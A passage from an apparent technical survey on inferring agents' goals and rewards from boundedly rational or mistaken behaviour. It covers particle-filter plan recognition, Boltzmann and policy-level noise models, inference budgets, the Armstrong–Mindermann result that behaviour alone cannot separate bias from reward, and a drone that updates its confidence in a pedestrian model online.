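4. Follow that route without reconsidering, and search again only when it ends or something unexpected happens.

The rough estimate in step 2 can lead the solver to waste a key. If the estimate measures distance through the maze as though the doors were open, reaching the space behind the first door looks like good progress towards the blue gem.

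The observer cannot list every plan the agent might have, so it uses a particle filter. Each particle is one guess at the agent's goal and current plan. The observer simulates the planner for each particle, gives more weight to particles whose moves match the real agent's, and replaces poor matches with copies of good ones. It can also bring back a goal it had dropped, or redo a particle's plan from the point where the predicted path went wrong. Because the simulated agents plan only a little at a time, the observer never has to solve the whole puzzle for every goal. This helps because one of the test domains has about 10³⁰ states.

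### Failed plans and ordinary mistakes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with two Boltzmann observers. One sampled states at random to compute its Q-values. The other, the oracle, was given the states the test agents would visit, which no real observer could know in advance. They also tested a plan-recognition method, which finds the best way to complete the agent's route to each goal and assigns the goal a lower probability the longer this completed route is than the shortest one.

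In one failed run, the agent wanted a blue gem but ignored two keys it needed. It turned towards the first door at step 19 and used up its only key at step 21. The particle filter identified the blue gem at step 19, and its answer did not change after that. The oracle still rated a red gem as more likely, partly because its discount factor of 0.9 made distant gems worth so little that a nearer gem fitted the agent's steps better. When the agent used its key, the plan-recognition method defaulted to treating all three gems as equally likely, although it had already ruled out the red one. In another failed run, the method chose the yellow gem because that was the only one the agent could still reach.

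These cases are illustrative, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give no accuracy rate for failed plans. Most domains in their larger tests do not allow irreversible failure. In these tests, the agent carried a taxi passenger, collected gems, stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, or attacked computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way through runs in which the agent planned imperfectly.

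| Domain | Goals | Particle filter | Boltzmann | Boltzmann oracle | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Block words | 5 | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Server attacks | 20 | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer scored 33% and 5%, the same as guessing, because the puzzles were too large for it to compute useful Q-values. Its poor results there are therefore evidence of how much computation it needs, and only weak evidence about whether the noise assumption is wrong. The plan-recognition method was the most accurate in every domain, although it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step as the particle filter.

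This is surprising because the researchers generated these runs with the same planner that the particle filter assumes. On average, no method can beat an exact Bayesian observer with the right model, so the shortfall probably comes from approximating the calculation with only 10 particles per goal. In this study, the richer model was faster and handled failed plans better, but it did not rank goals more accurately after ordinary mistakes.

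Five people also solved some of the puzzles with assigned goals. The particle filter ranked the right goal first in 79% of their gem puzzles and 73% of their block puzzles, which is encouraging for a planner that nobody had fitted to human behavior. But the program saved a person's actions only once they had reached the goal, so these runs are a poor test of inference from failed human plans.

### What people make of other people's mistakes

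Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked a handful of people to infer goals from ten runs, six of them inefficient or failed. The particle filter's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgments, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann oracle. In one run, the agent set off without a key it needed and then went back for it. When the agent turned back, the inferred goal switched to the blue gem for both people and the particle filter. The oracle still assigned more probability to the yellow gem, because it treats walking back as another random mistake.

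*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the planner to make three kinds of mistake. It can plan badly, as before. It can carry out an action it did not plan. It can also briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" when it wants "pear".

Their first experiment used 16 runs in the gem maze, with 18 participants in the analysis. In one run, an agent that wanted a red gem spent its key on the first of two doors, as in the corridor example. People identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the door opened at step 8, though they could see that the agent would never reach it. The full model did the same. The Boltzmann observer lowered the probability of the red gem at that moment and raised that of the yellow gem, which needed no key.

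Across all 16 runs, the full model's correlation with people was 0.87. The Boltzmann observer matched people best with β = 0.125, the lowest value the researchers tried. This suggests that it could accommodate the bad plans only by treating the agent as nearly random.

The second experiment used lettered blocks and had 27 participants. The full model's correlation was 0.86. When the agent spelled "paer", people and the full model inferred "pear". The Boltzmann observer assigned higher probability to goals such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

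The simpler model was sometimes as good or better. In the gem maze, models that assumed only random slips matched people slightly better on runs where the agent only slipped. In the block puzzles, the Boltzmann observer did well even on short-sighted plans, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, and a mistake that short looks much like noise. Modelling plans makes the most difference when a mistake lasts for many steps or cannot be undone.

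People do not seem to need to identify an agent's mistake correctly to infer its goal. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the agent had made a mistake, 81% noticed one in the maze and 70% in the block puzzles. In the block puzzles, they identified slips correctly only 20% of the time.

Later versions of this approach put some Boltzmann noise back. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes an agent that plans with limited computation and then chooses its actions by the Boltzmann formula. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the rules of the puzzle for a similar inference engine. They showed people identical movements under different rules. Under one rule, for example, a key opens every door of its colour, so using the only key on the first door is no mistake. Their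 system matched people's judgments better than large models such as OpenAI's o3 did when asked for the answers directly.

### Taking the same wrong route every day

A bad habit can also persist from one plan to the next. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the person only wants to get to work, the Boltzmann formula gives the same forecast on day five as on day one, because under the formula past choices don't affect the next one.

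Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead. A policy π is a rule for how to act in every situation, and J(π) is the total reward it can be expected to earn:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

The observer starts by assigning higher probabilities to good policies than to bad ones, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person act. The person keeps the same policy, so each action reveals something about the next.

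In a simplified version, suppose the Boltzmann formula gives route B 70%, A 20% and C 10%, but the person picks a usual route once, with those probabilities, then takes it on 90% of days and each of the other two on 5%. A forecast that accounts for this habit gives route A 22% at first, 75% after one day on A and 90% after four, while the Boltzmann forecast stays at 20%.

The same change affects goal inference. Suppose the observer also considers that the person might like the scenery on route A, and would then take A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 20%. For the Boltzmann observer, each trip on A multiplies the odds that the person likes the scenery by 3.5, so four trips multiply them by about 150. For the observer who allows for habits, all four trips together multiply the odds by only 3.5, because they reflect a single choice. This observer can still infer that the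 person would welcome hearing about route B.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The observer knew the aim of the game and predicted each player's next action. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted no better than chance. The policy model did almost as well as a neural network trained on many other people's games, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

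Laidlaw and Dragan qualify the comparison with chance in an appendix. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", or doing nothing, so a model could score well by predicting that players would stand still. With those actions excluded, the Boltzmann model did better, though still worse than the policy model and the network trained on people. The same check showed that the observer needs to know the player's goal as well as their habits. A version of the policy model that ignored the reward had seemed as good as the full model, but it predicted poorly when tested without the "stay" actions.

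Better prediction also carried over only partly to cooperation. Laidlaw and Dragan trained computer partners to play with each model of a person, then tested them with a neural network that imitated human players. Partners trained with the policy model generally scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model. But partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as partners that could not, even though learning from earlier actions is the policy model's main advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are harder to train. They expect the policy model to improve goal inference too, but did not test it with unknown goals.

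### Near-duplicate routes

The walker going round a table showed that the Boltzmann formula favours whichever side has more versions of a route. *LESS is More* proposes a correction, which divides each route's weight by its total similarity to all the available routes, including itself:

P(route) ∝ exp(R(route)) / Σ s(route, route′)

R is the route's reward, and s is the similarity between two routes, which in this simplified scale runs from 0 for unrelated routes to 1 for identical ones. Suppose there are three equally good routes, one on the left and two on the right. The left route is unrelated to the others, so its total similarity is 1, which is its similarity to itself. If the two right routes have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, each has a total of 1.9.

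| Similarity of the right-hand routes | Left | Each right-hand route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 26% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

The Boltzmann formula gives the first row whatever the similarity.

The Boltzmann model also makes the observer learn unequal amounts from equally informative choices. Suppose the observer is deciding whether the walker is indifferent between the sides or values one side by 1 more than the other. With identical right-hand routes, the corrected model multiplies the odds that the walker prefers the chosen side by 1.46, whichever side that is. The Boltzmann model multiplies them by 1.73 if the walker goes left and by 1.27 if the walker goes right. The observer therefore learns too much from the choice of a route with few similar alternatives and too little when there are many.

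*LESS is More* describes a small study of how people choose between routes. When 40 people had one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5% picked the left. Another 37 people had three similar routes on the right instead of one, and 41% of them picked the left. This result clearly contradicts the Boltzmann formula's prediction of 23% and is closer to the corrected model's prediction of 47.5%. But with 37 people the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so adding similar routes may have had a moderate effect that the corrected model misses. People also preferred one of the three right-hand routes to the other two, which neither model predicted.

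Whether the corrected model improves goal inference depends on the data. In simulations, each model inferred rewards better when the simulated person followed that model. In another test, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a mug, and the observer inferred their preferences by comparing their paths with randomly sampled alternatives. For single demonstrations of keeping the mug away from a laptop, the corrected model's conclusions depended less on the sample than the Boltzmann model's did when the sample contained 100 alternatives or fewer. With 300 or more, there was no clear difference. When the observer pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model's conclusions were more consistent.

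Consistent inferences can still be wrong, and the researchers had no true preferences to check them against. The Boltzmann observer gives most weight to the demonstrations with the fewest similar alternatives, so it could reach the same wrong answer every time.

### How much thinking did the agent do?

The Boltzmann formula also leaves out how hard a good action is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent that goes to an orange star instead of a blue one when both are easy to reach. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to work out without becoming longer, the agent goes to the blue one. A limited search can explain this switch, but the Boltzmann formula cannot, because the true values of the options have not changed.

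Their model treats the amount of computation as an unknown and averages over it:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | agent) × P(a | s, R, b)

Here b is the budget and R the reward function. The observer fits the reward function together with each agent's distribution of budgets. Running a separate search for every budget would take a lot of computation, but many planning methods improve their answer step by step. A 20-step search also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps, so the observer gets them without extra computation.

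In a maze with five exits, simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model with a fixed budget of 20. The budget model also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model inferred much the same β for all of them. The agents followed the budget model exactly, so the conditions were ideal for it.

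The gain was much smaller for human chess players. Jacob and colleagues modelled them with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and estimates how good each position is. The budget was the number of positions the search added to the tree. They trained the underlying networks on about 6 million moves from online games, then tested the models on 12,040 others.

| Model | Moves predicted correctly |
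|---|---|
| Imitation of human moves, with no search | 42.06% |
| Search with a fixed budget of 100 | 43.64% |
| Search with fitted reliance on first instincts | 43.77% |
| Search with fitted budgets | 44.17% |

The last two models were fitted separately to players of different strengths. Fitting budgets instead of reliance on instinct gained 0.4 percentage points, or about 48 moves. Most of the improvement over imitation came from including any search. The comparison doesn't test goal inference, since every model assumed that the players wanted to win.

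But the inferred budgets were higher, as one would expect, for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and for games with more time to think. An observer could use this pattern to predict how someone's play would change in a faster game, an ability that a single accuracy figure doesn't measure.

In a third test, one person described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. A speaker with a larger budget thinks further about how the listener will interpret each word. When Jacob and colleagues fitted budgets by players' skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When they fitted budgets by difficulty, the budget model did worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. Even a listener who took every description literally scored 83.3%, so a better model of the speaker had little left to explain. The inferred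 budgets did suggest that speakers reasoned about their listeners only in the hardest rounds.

### Budgets that change from moment to moment

A person's planning depth can change with the situation. Kim and colleagues, who infer planning depth together with the reward, cite earlier evidence that people plan less deeply under time pressure and that a large loss can stop them from exploring a line of action further, even if it leads to something good. Kim and colleagues also found that the planning depths they inferred were associated with differences between individuals.

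Memory limits matter as well as computational ones, but *More than Irrational* notes that work on inference budgets and mistaken world models has mostly left them out. An agent that forgets where it saw a key may behave just like one that never planned to fetch it.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines several of these limits in a model of AI agents. Discounting and limited planning determine which consequences count and how much. Boltzmann noise, a bias towards repeating earlier actions and occasional lapses then affect the choice. Such a model can represent both a bad plan and a bad habit, but the same odd action may then have several possible explanations. The observer needs to see the agent in situations where those explanations lead to different behaviour.

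An observer who can choose the situations may be able to arrange this, which is the aim of *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*. In the corridor puzzle, the observer could put the two spare keys beside the left-hand door. An agent that wanted the blue gem but could plan only a few steps ahead would now pick them up, while one that wanted the yellow gem would walk past them.

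## An agent with an unknown bias: learning the bias from behaviour

Moving the keys helps an observer who already has specific explanations to compare, such as a liking for yellow gems and a short planning depth. An observer who does not know how an agent errs has to learn both the error and the goal from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, however much of it the observer sees.

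An agent can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer sees π and must infer p and R.

When the planner is unknown, every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem, since a planner can ignore the reward there too.

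### Three explanations of one poker player

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. Suppose calling wins her 10 if her cards are strong and loses her 10 if they are weak, while folding costs nothing. The observer knows that Alice always calls with strong cards and folds with weak ones.

| Planner | Reward for calling with strong cards | Reward for calling with weak cards |
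|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 10 | −10 |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −10 | 10 |
| Calls with strong cards and folds with weak ones, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

Folding has a reward of 0 in every row, and every row produces exactly Alice's choices. She may want money and play well, want to lose money and always do the opposite of what would achieve that, or want nothing and follow a rule.

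The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry for a single choice, because reversing the signs of both β and the Q-values leaves their product unchanged. The formula also has a milder ambiguity between β and the scale of the rewards. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that this ambiguity also arises in competitive games.

Suppose a program takes over Alice's hand and maximises the reward it has inferred. If it has inferred the reward in the first row, it plays as she does. If it has inferred the one in the second, it folds her strong cards and calls with her weak ones, which leaves her 10 worse off on every hand. The program can't protect her by playing cautiously. If each action's reward could be anything from −10 to 10, the largest possible loss on one choice is 20. Whatever the program does, its expected loss is at least 10 for some reward function, and choosing by coin toss keeps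 the expected loss to at most 10. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result, that the worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss, from earlier work on corrupted reward signals.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

The second explanation of Alice looks contrived, so an observer might hope to exclude it with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has three steps.

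1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do this is short. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A planner that ignores rewards is just the policy with a few extra instructions, and a reward of zero everywhere is trivial to write. This pair is therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. The pair (−p, −R) is therefore about as simple as (p, R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as a cost.

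These results hold in any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than these. It would have to specify, for example, why seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so a reasonable explanation includes judgements about mistakes that the behaviour does not settle.

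The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, because these considerations show that a reasonable explanation of a person is complex, but not that it is more complex than the person's behaviour. If people do roughly plan towards goals, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour may also plan towards goals.

The proved results also don't rule out simplicity helping. "About as simple" means within a fixed number of bits, and under the usual prior each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a gap of 10 bits would favour the simpler pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the reasonable pair is the simpler one, so the observer could favour the wrong pair for Alice by the same odds.

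### What this means for prediction

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can already predict every action, so all three explanations of Alice give the same forecast. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on their result, compares these explanations to general relativity and a rival theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the relative probability of the two theories, and a physicist could make predictions with either. The essay argues that the choice does matter for preferences, because a machine that maximised the wrong ones would behave very differently.

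Real observers have limited data, and explanations that fit it equally well may predict different future behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another Alice, who is attracted to Bob and wants him to win. She ignores her cards and uses how confident Bob seems to judge who will win.

| Alice's cards | Bob's manner | Wants money, judges by cards | Wants Bob to win, judges by manner |
|---|---|---|---|
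| Strong | Confident | Calls | Calls |
| Strong | Hesitant | Calls | Folds |
| Weak | Confident | Folds | Calls |
| Weak | Hesitant | Folds | Folds |

An observer who has seen Alice only with strong cards against a confident Bob cannot tell which Alice is playing, so the forecast for weak cards against a confident Bob depends on the observer's prior. The observer could find out by watching her play that hand, but could not tell from any hand whether Alice wants money or wants to lose it and always acts against that goal.

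The theorem therefore doesn't prevent ordinary forecasting. An observer can still prefer simple rules that fit the data, and "calls with strong cards" is a good one that needs no reward function. The choice of planner-reward pair matters when the observer combines the inferred reward with a different planner or environment. For instance, to predict how Alice would play after a poker lesson, the observer has to keep her reward and change her planner.

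Rawat and Rust show how a reward can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly and still fail to predict it in a new environment. If the observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, the standard noisy planner reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. But the observer has then counted an action's consequences as part of its immediate value. If a puzzle solver goes right to fetch a key, the observer would infer that the solver enjoys going right, and would still expect it to go right if someone moved the key to the left.

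Many combinations of rewards, beliefs and discount factor can fit the same behaviour, because there are far more unknowns than observations. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, Rawat and Rust's formulas give 10 independent action probabilities to observe, but 211 unknown numbers. They also cite proofs that some forecasts about new conditions are the same for every combination that fits, so an observer can make those forecasts without finding the true one.

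### Training a network to stand in for the bias

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few weak assumptions would be enough in practice. Their first assumption was that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They modelled the agent's planner with a neural network, which took a map and its rewards as input, approximated the Bellman update, and output a probability for each action. The network was differentiable, so they could calculate how a small change to its weights or the rewards would affect those probabilities. This let them fit the planner to known rewards, fit the rewards to a known planner, or adjust both at once.

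They tried two versions:

- With known rewards, they trained the planner on 7,000 tasks whose rewards they gave it. They then held it fixed and inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
- Without known rewards, they assumed that the agent was near-optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the biased agent's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

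Each task was a 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. An agent could slip sideways when it moved. The simulated agents were an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, an overconfident planner that underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one that overestimated it. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve agents in all.

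To score an inferred reward function, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for it and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either optimal or Boltzmann agents, without adapting it to the biased ones. They also tried an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. The table averages the scores over the six agents without noise and the six with noise.

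| Observer's planner | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann agent | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, not learned | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions overall, but for agents without noise it did no better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because such agents usually end up at the best square, and an observer needs to know little more than where that square is to score well.

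The noisy hyperbolic discounters give the clearest evidence that the network learned a bias. With known rewards, the learned planner scored about 99% for both the naive and sophisticated kinds, while the network that assumed Boltzmann agents scored 77% and 75%. Without known rewards, the learned planner scored 76% and 77%, almost no better than the network that assumed Boltzmann agents.

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. They judged that learning the bias helped much less than replacing an exact planner with a network hurt. For the optimal agent, the exact planner scored 98%, while both learned planners scored below 90%. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need a middle ground between learning from data and building in known human biases.

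That verdict fits the agents without noise better than the others. On the noisy agents, the exact planner averaged 48%, far below either learned planner, because its assumption that the agents were near-optimal was wrong. The verdict is also based on the networks of 2019, and better ones would reduce the loss. A more lasting limitation is that the agents were simulated, with one bias each, and the observer had thousands of tasks to learn from.

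### The best forecasts came with the worst rewards

Shah and colleagues also trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, without starting near optimality. The resulting reward functions were almost worthless, earning 2.6% of the maximum. But this version was the best at predicting what the agents would do on new grids with the same rewards and different walls. It predicted 69% of their actions on average, compared with 61% for the version that started near optimality and 60% for the one with known rewards. The exact planner showed the reverse pattern with the optimal agent, inferring the most accurate rewards but predicting only 26% of its actions. (Accuracy was low in general partly because several moves were often equally good.)

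When an observer trains a planner and a reward function together, they only have to fit the behaviour as a pair. The planner might learn to seek out squares with low rewards, and the observer could then assign low rewards to the agent's favourite squares and still predict its behaviour well. Anyone who read those rewards as the agent's values would get them backwards. Accurate predictions on new maps are a harder test than predictions on old ones, but they are not enough to show that an inferred reward is right.

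### What further assumptions can rule out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation alone cannot supply. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Researchers have proposed several, and the three explanations of Alice are a useful test of each.

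**Known rewards on some tasks.** If the observer knows that Alice wants to win money in a tournament, her good play rules out the planner that does the opposite of what she wants. But a planner could work normally in the tournament and ignore rewards everywhere else, so the observer must also assume that she plans the same way in other games. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed a won game was worth 1 and a lost game 0 to professional tennis players, then inferred their beliefs about where to serve. Those values are safe to assume in a professional match, but few goals outside games are as clear.

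Suppose an agent has the same bias in every task but behaves differently in two tasks that differ only in their rewards. This rules out a planner that ignores rewards, but not one that minimises them, because minimising −R produces the same behaviour as maximising R. Shah and colleagues recognised this and added an assumption of near-optimality to exclude the reward-minimising planner.

An observer who assumes that the agent is near-optimal also has to limit the possible rewards. Otherwise, the observer could infer a reward function, described by Armstrong and Mindermann, that gives 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else. Under this reward function, the agent is perfectly rational and has no biases, so a person who walks to a closed café must have wanted to walk to a closed café. Shah and colleagues limited the possible rewards by allowing rewards for squares but not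 for individual moves.

An observer who assumes less about the planner can learn less about the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer who assumes only that a learner's average loss from choosing worse actions shrinks towards zero. They prove that this observer can work out which action is best, but cannot be sure of learning how good the others are. An observer who knows that the learner is approaching Boltzmann choice, and knows β, can also learn how much better one action is than another. The weaker assumption is enough to predict what the learner will mostly do in the same setting, but not what it would do if the best action became unavailable.

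**Assumptions from psychology.** *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) used a theory that people plan with a simplified picture of a scene, which includes only the objects that seem worth attending to. It added habits, such as a tendency to ignore ice on the road, and tried to infer the strength of each habit from how simulated drivers behaved. The method worked well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so high that drivers paid attention to them whatever their habits.

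One of the drivers, who tended to ignore ice, crossed two icy patches about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a standard model in which the driver saw everything but might get a bonus for driving on ice. Even with fitted noise and discounting, the model predicted that the driver would cross one patch, largely avoid the other and sometimes fail to reach the goal. An observer can at least tell from such an obvious misfit that the model is wrong. A more flexible model, with a separate reward for every move, could have fitted the behaviour anyway and left the observer unaware of the problem.

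A theory of this kind excludes all three of the theorem's odd planners, and Chan and colleagues' results suggest that it can help even if it gets only the type of bias right. But Banerjee and colleagues gave the observer the driver's true reward function and left learning the reward and the bias together to future work. Psychologists who measure biases in the laboratory also assume that their participants want certain things, such as more money rather than less, so their findings depend on a normative assumption too, though usually one that few people would dispute.

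**Asking the agent.** If Alice tells the observer that she wants to win money, her answer is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. An Alice who always does the opposite of what would achieve her goals might give the same answer. Real people's answers have more ordinary faults. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people report about their own values.

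Asking more people helps only with the biases on which they differ. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models from people's judgments, divides each judge's bias into a shared part and a personal part. If three judges overrate long answers by 1, 2 and 3 points, the shared part is 2 points. The paper proves that a model can absorb the shared part into its reward as if people really valued length; the model cannot absorb the differences between judges in the same way.

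An observer can learn more by asking a different kind of question than by collecting more responses to the same one. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), a model estimates both an answer's average value and how much that value varies. Comparisons between answers cannot determine both, because doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every comparison unchanged. The paper proves that the observer can recover both by also learning how likely each answer is to exceed two fixed standards. If an answer exceeds a standard of 0 with a probability of 84% and a standard of 1 with a probability of 50%, its average value is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. This fixes the scale, but if everyone overrates long answers, the estimated averages for those answers will still be too high.

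Biechy and colleagues study a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns which ones pay off. If the person mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that succeeds 40% of the time seems to succeed 70% of the time. The person then acts exactly like an unbiased person whose option does succeed 70% of the time.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. The more they trust an option, the more they discount its failures. If the observer makes a trusted option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives up on it, while a person with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of forced failures can distinguish the two as reliably as the observer wishes, if the person initially trusted the option enough. But the proof assumes that both people want the option that pays off most.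 Someone who just likes the option would also keep choosing it, so the observer must already know the person's goal for the test to reveal the bias.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote two programs for Alice that estimate her chance of winning. One uses the cards and calls if the chance is above one half, while the other uses Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read the program would know which Alice was playing after a single hand. But the observer would have to be sure that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented that chance, and human brains don't have labelled variables.

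## A walker avoiding a spill: estimating rationality online

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot learn from behaviour alone how an agent errs. But the observer can still measure how well its model has been predicting the agent, and trust the next forecast less when the last few have failed. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tried this with a quadcopter drone sharing a room with a walking person. The drone's model assumes that she will walk straight to a known spot, but she steps round spilled coffee that the drone cannot see.

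Her behaviour is sensible, and she has the goal that the robot assumes, but she knows about the spill and the robot does not. In the case of the closed café, the observer knew more than the agent. If the robot kept relying on its model, it would leave her too little room. It also could not count on dodging her at the last moment, because she walks at about 1 metre per second and it plans to fly at no more than 0.25 metres per second in any one direction.

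### What β measures

Researchers have traditionally read β as a trait of the agent, with a low value for someone who chooses carelessly. Fisac and colleagues point out that an observer's estimate of β falls whenever the agent's actions stop matching the Q-values. A person wandering aimlessly, avoiding a spill or walking briskly to a place that isn't on the robot's list of goals can produce the same low estimate. They therefore call β *model confidence*, a measure of how well the observer's model currently explains the agent's behavior.

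The Boltzmann formula stays the same under this reading, but the observer treats a low β as a reason to doubt its forecast, not as evidence that the walker is careless. It also makes sense for β to change from second to second, since a model can fit a person well on one side of the room and badly on the other. Ghosal and colleagues' fitted observer instead used a fixed β, estimated in advance from behaviour with known goals.

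### Updating β at every step

In the robot's model, the walker's reward is minus the distance she walks. The Q-value of taking a step u from position x towards a goal at g is

Q(x, u) = −|u| − |x + u − g|

The first term is the length of the step and the second is the straight-line distance still to go. If the goal is far away, a one-metre step straight towards it wastes nothing, a step at right angles wastes about 1 metre, and a step directly away wastes 2. Standing still also wastes nothing, so the model does not count a pause as a mistake.

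The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. After each step it applies Bayes' rule:

new P(β) ∝ P(step | position, β) × old P(β)

This is the same calculation an observer uses to infer a goal. If she walks straight, high values of β gain probability because they made that step very likely, while low values gain if she turns aside.

To forecast her next step, the robot averages over β:

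P(next step) = Σ P(β) × P(next step | position, β)

Repeating this for later steps gives a map of where she may be at each future moment. The map is a narrow streak leading to the goal when most of the probability is on a high β, and it spreads into a cloud around her as probability moves to low values.

Suppose the robot considers only the values 0.05, 1 and 10 for β, and the walker, who has a distant goal, can take one-metre steps in any of eight directions. A step at right angles to the direction of the goal has a probability of 12% if β is 0.05, 10% if β is 1, and 0.004% if β is 10.

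Bayes' rule alone would react too slowly here. After twenty steps straight ahead, the odds of β = 10 over β = 1 would be about 35 billion to one. Each sideways step divides those odds by about 2,400, so she would have to take four in a row before β = 10 stopped being the most likely value. By then she would have passed the spill and possibly the robot.

Fisac and colleagues avoid this by assuming that β can drift. Between observations, the robot moves its probabilities slightly towards an even split over all values of β, which gives older evidence less and less weight. The table shows the example with this smoothing, where each probability moves 5% of the way to one third after every step.

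| What the walker has just done | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 | Forecast: straight on | Forecast: sideways to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walked straight for a long time | 2% | 2% | 96% | 87% | 0.5% |
| Taken one step sideways | 50% | 48% | 2% | 22% | 11% |
| Taken two more steps straight | 14% | 51% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Taken five more steps straight | 2% | 6% | 92% | 85% | 0.8% |

One surprising step is now enough to make the forecast cautious, however long she had been walking straight, and about five ordinary steps restore its confidence. More smoothing would let the robot recover faster, but it could never become very confident, because smoothing would keep moving some probability back to the low values. No smoothing rate would have helped with the first sideways step, to which the forecast gave only 0.5%, because the estimate can fall only after the model has begun to predict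 badly.

### When the goal is unknown too

A robot often has a list of places the person might be going. It can then keep a probability for every pair of a β and a goal, and update them together:

new P(β, goal) ∝ P(step | position, β, goal) × old P(β, goal)

Suppose there are two distant goals, one north and one west, and the robot starts with all its pairs equally likely. The table shows the result of three steps in one direction, this time without smoothing.

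| Direction of the three steps | Probability that β = 10 | Probability of the north goal | Forecast: same direction again |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 97% | 99.6% | 88% |
| West | 97% | 0.4% | 88% |
| South-east | Almost 0 | 50% | 12% |

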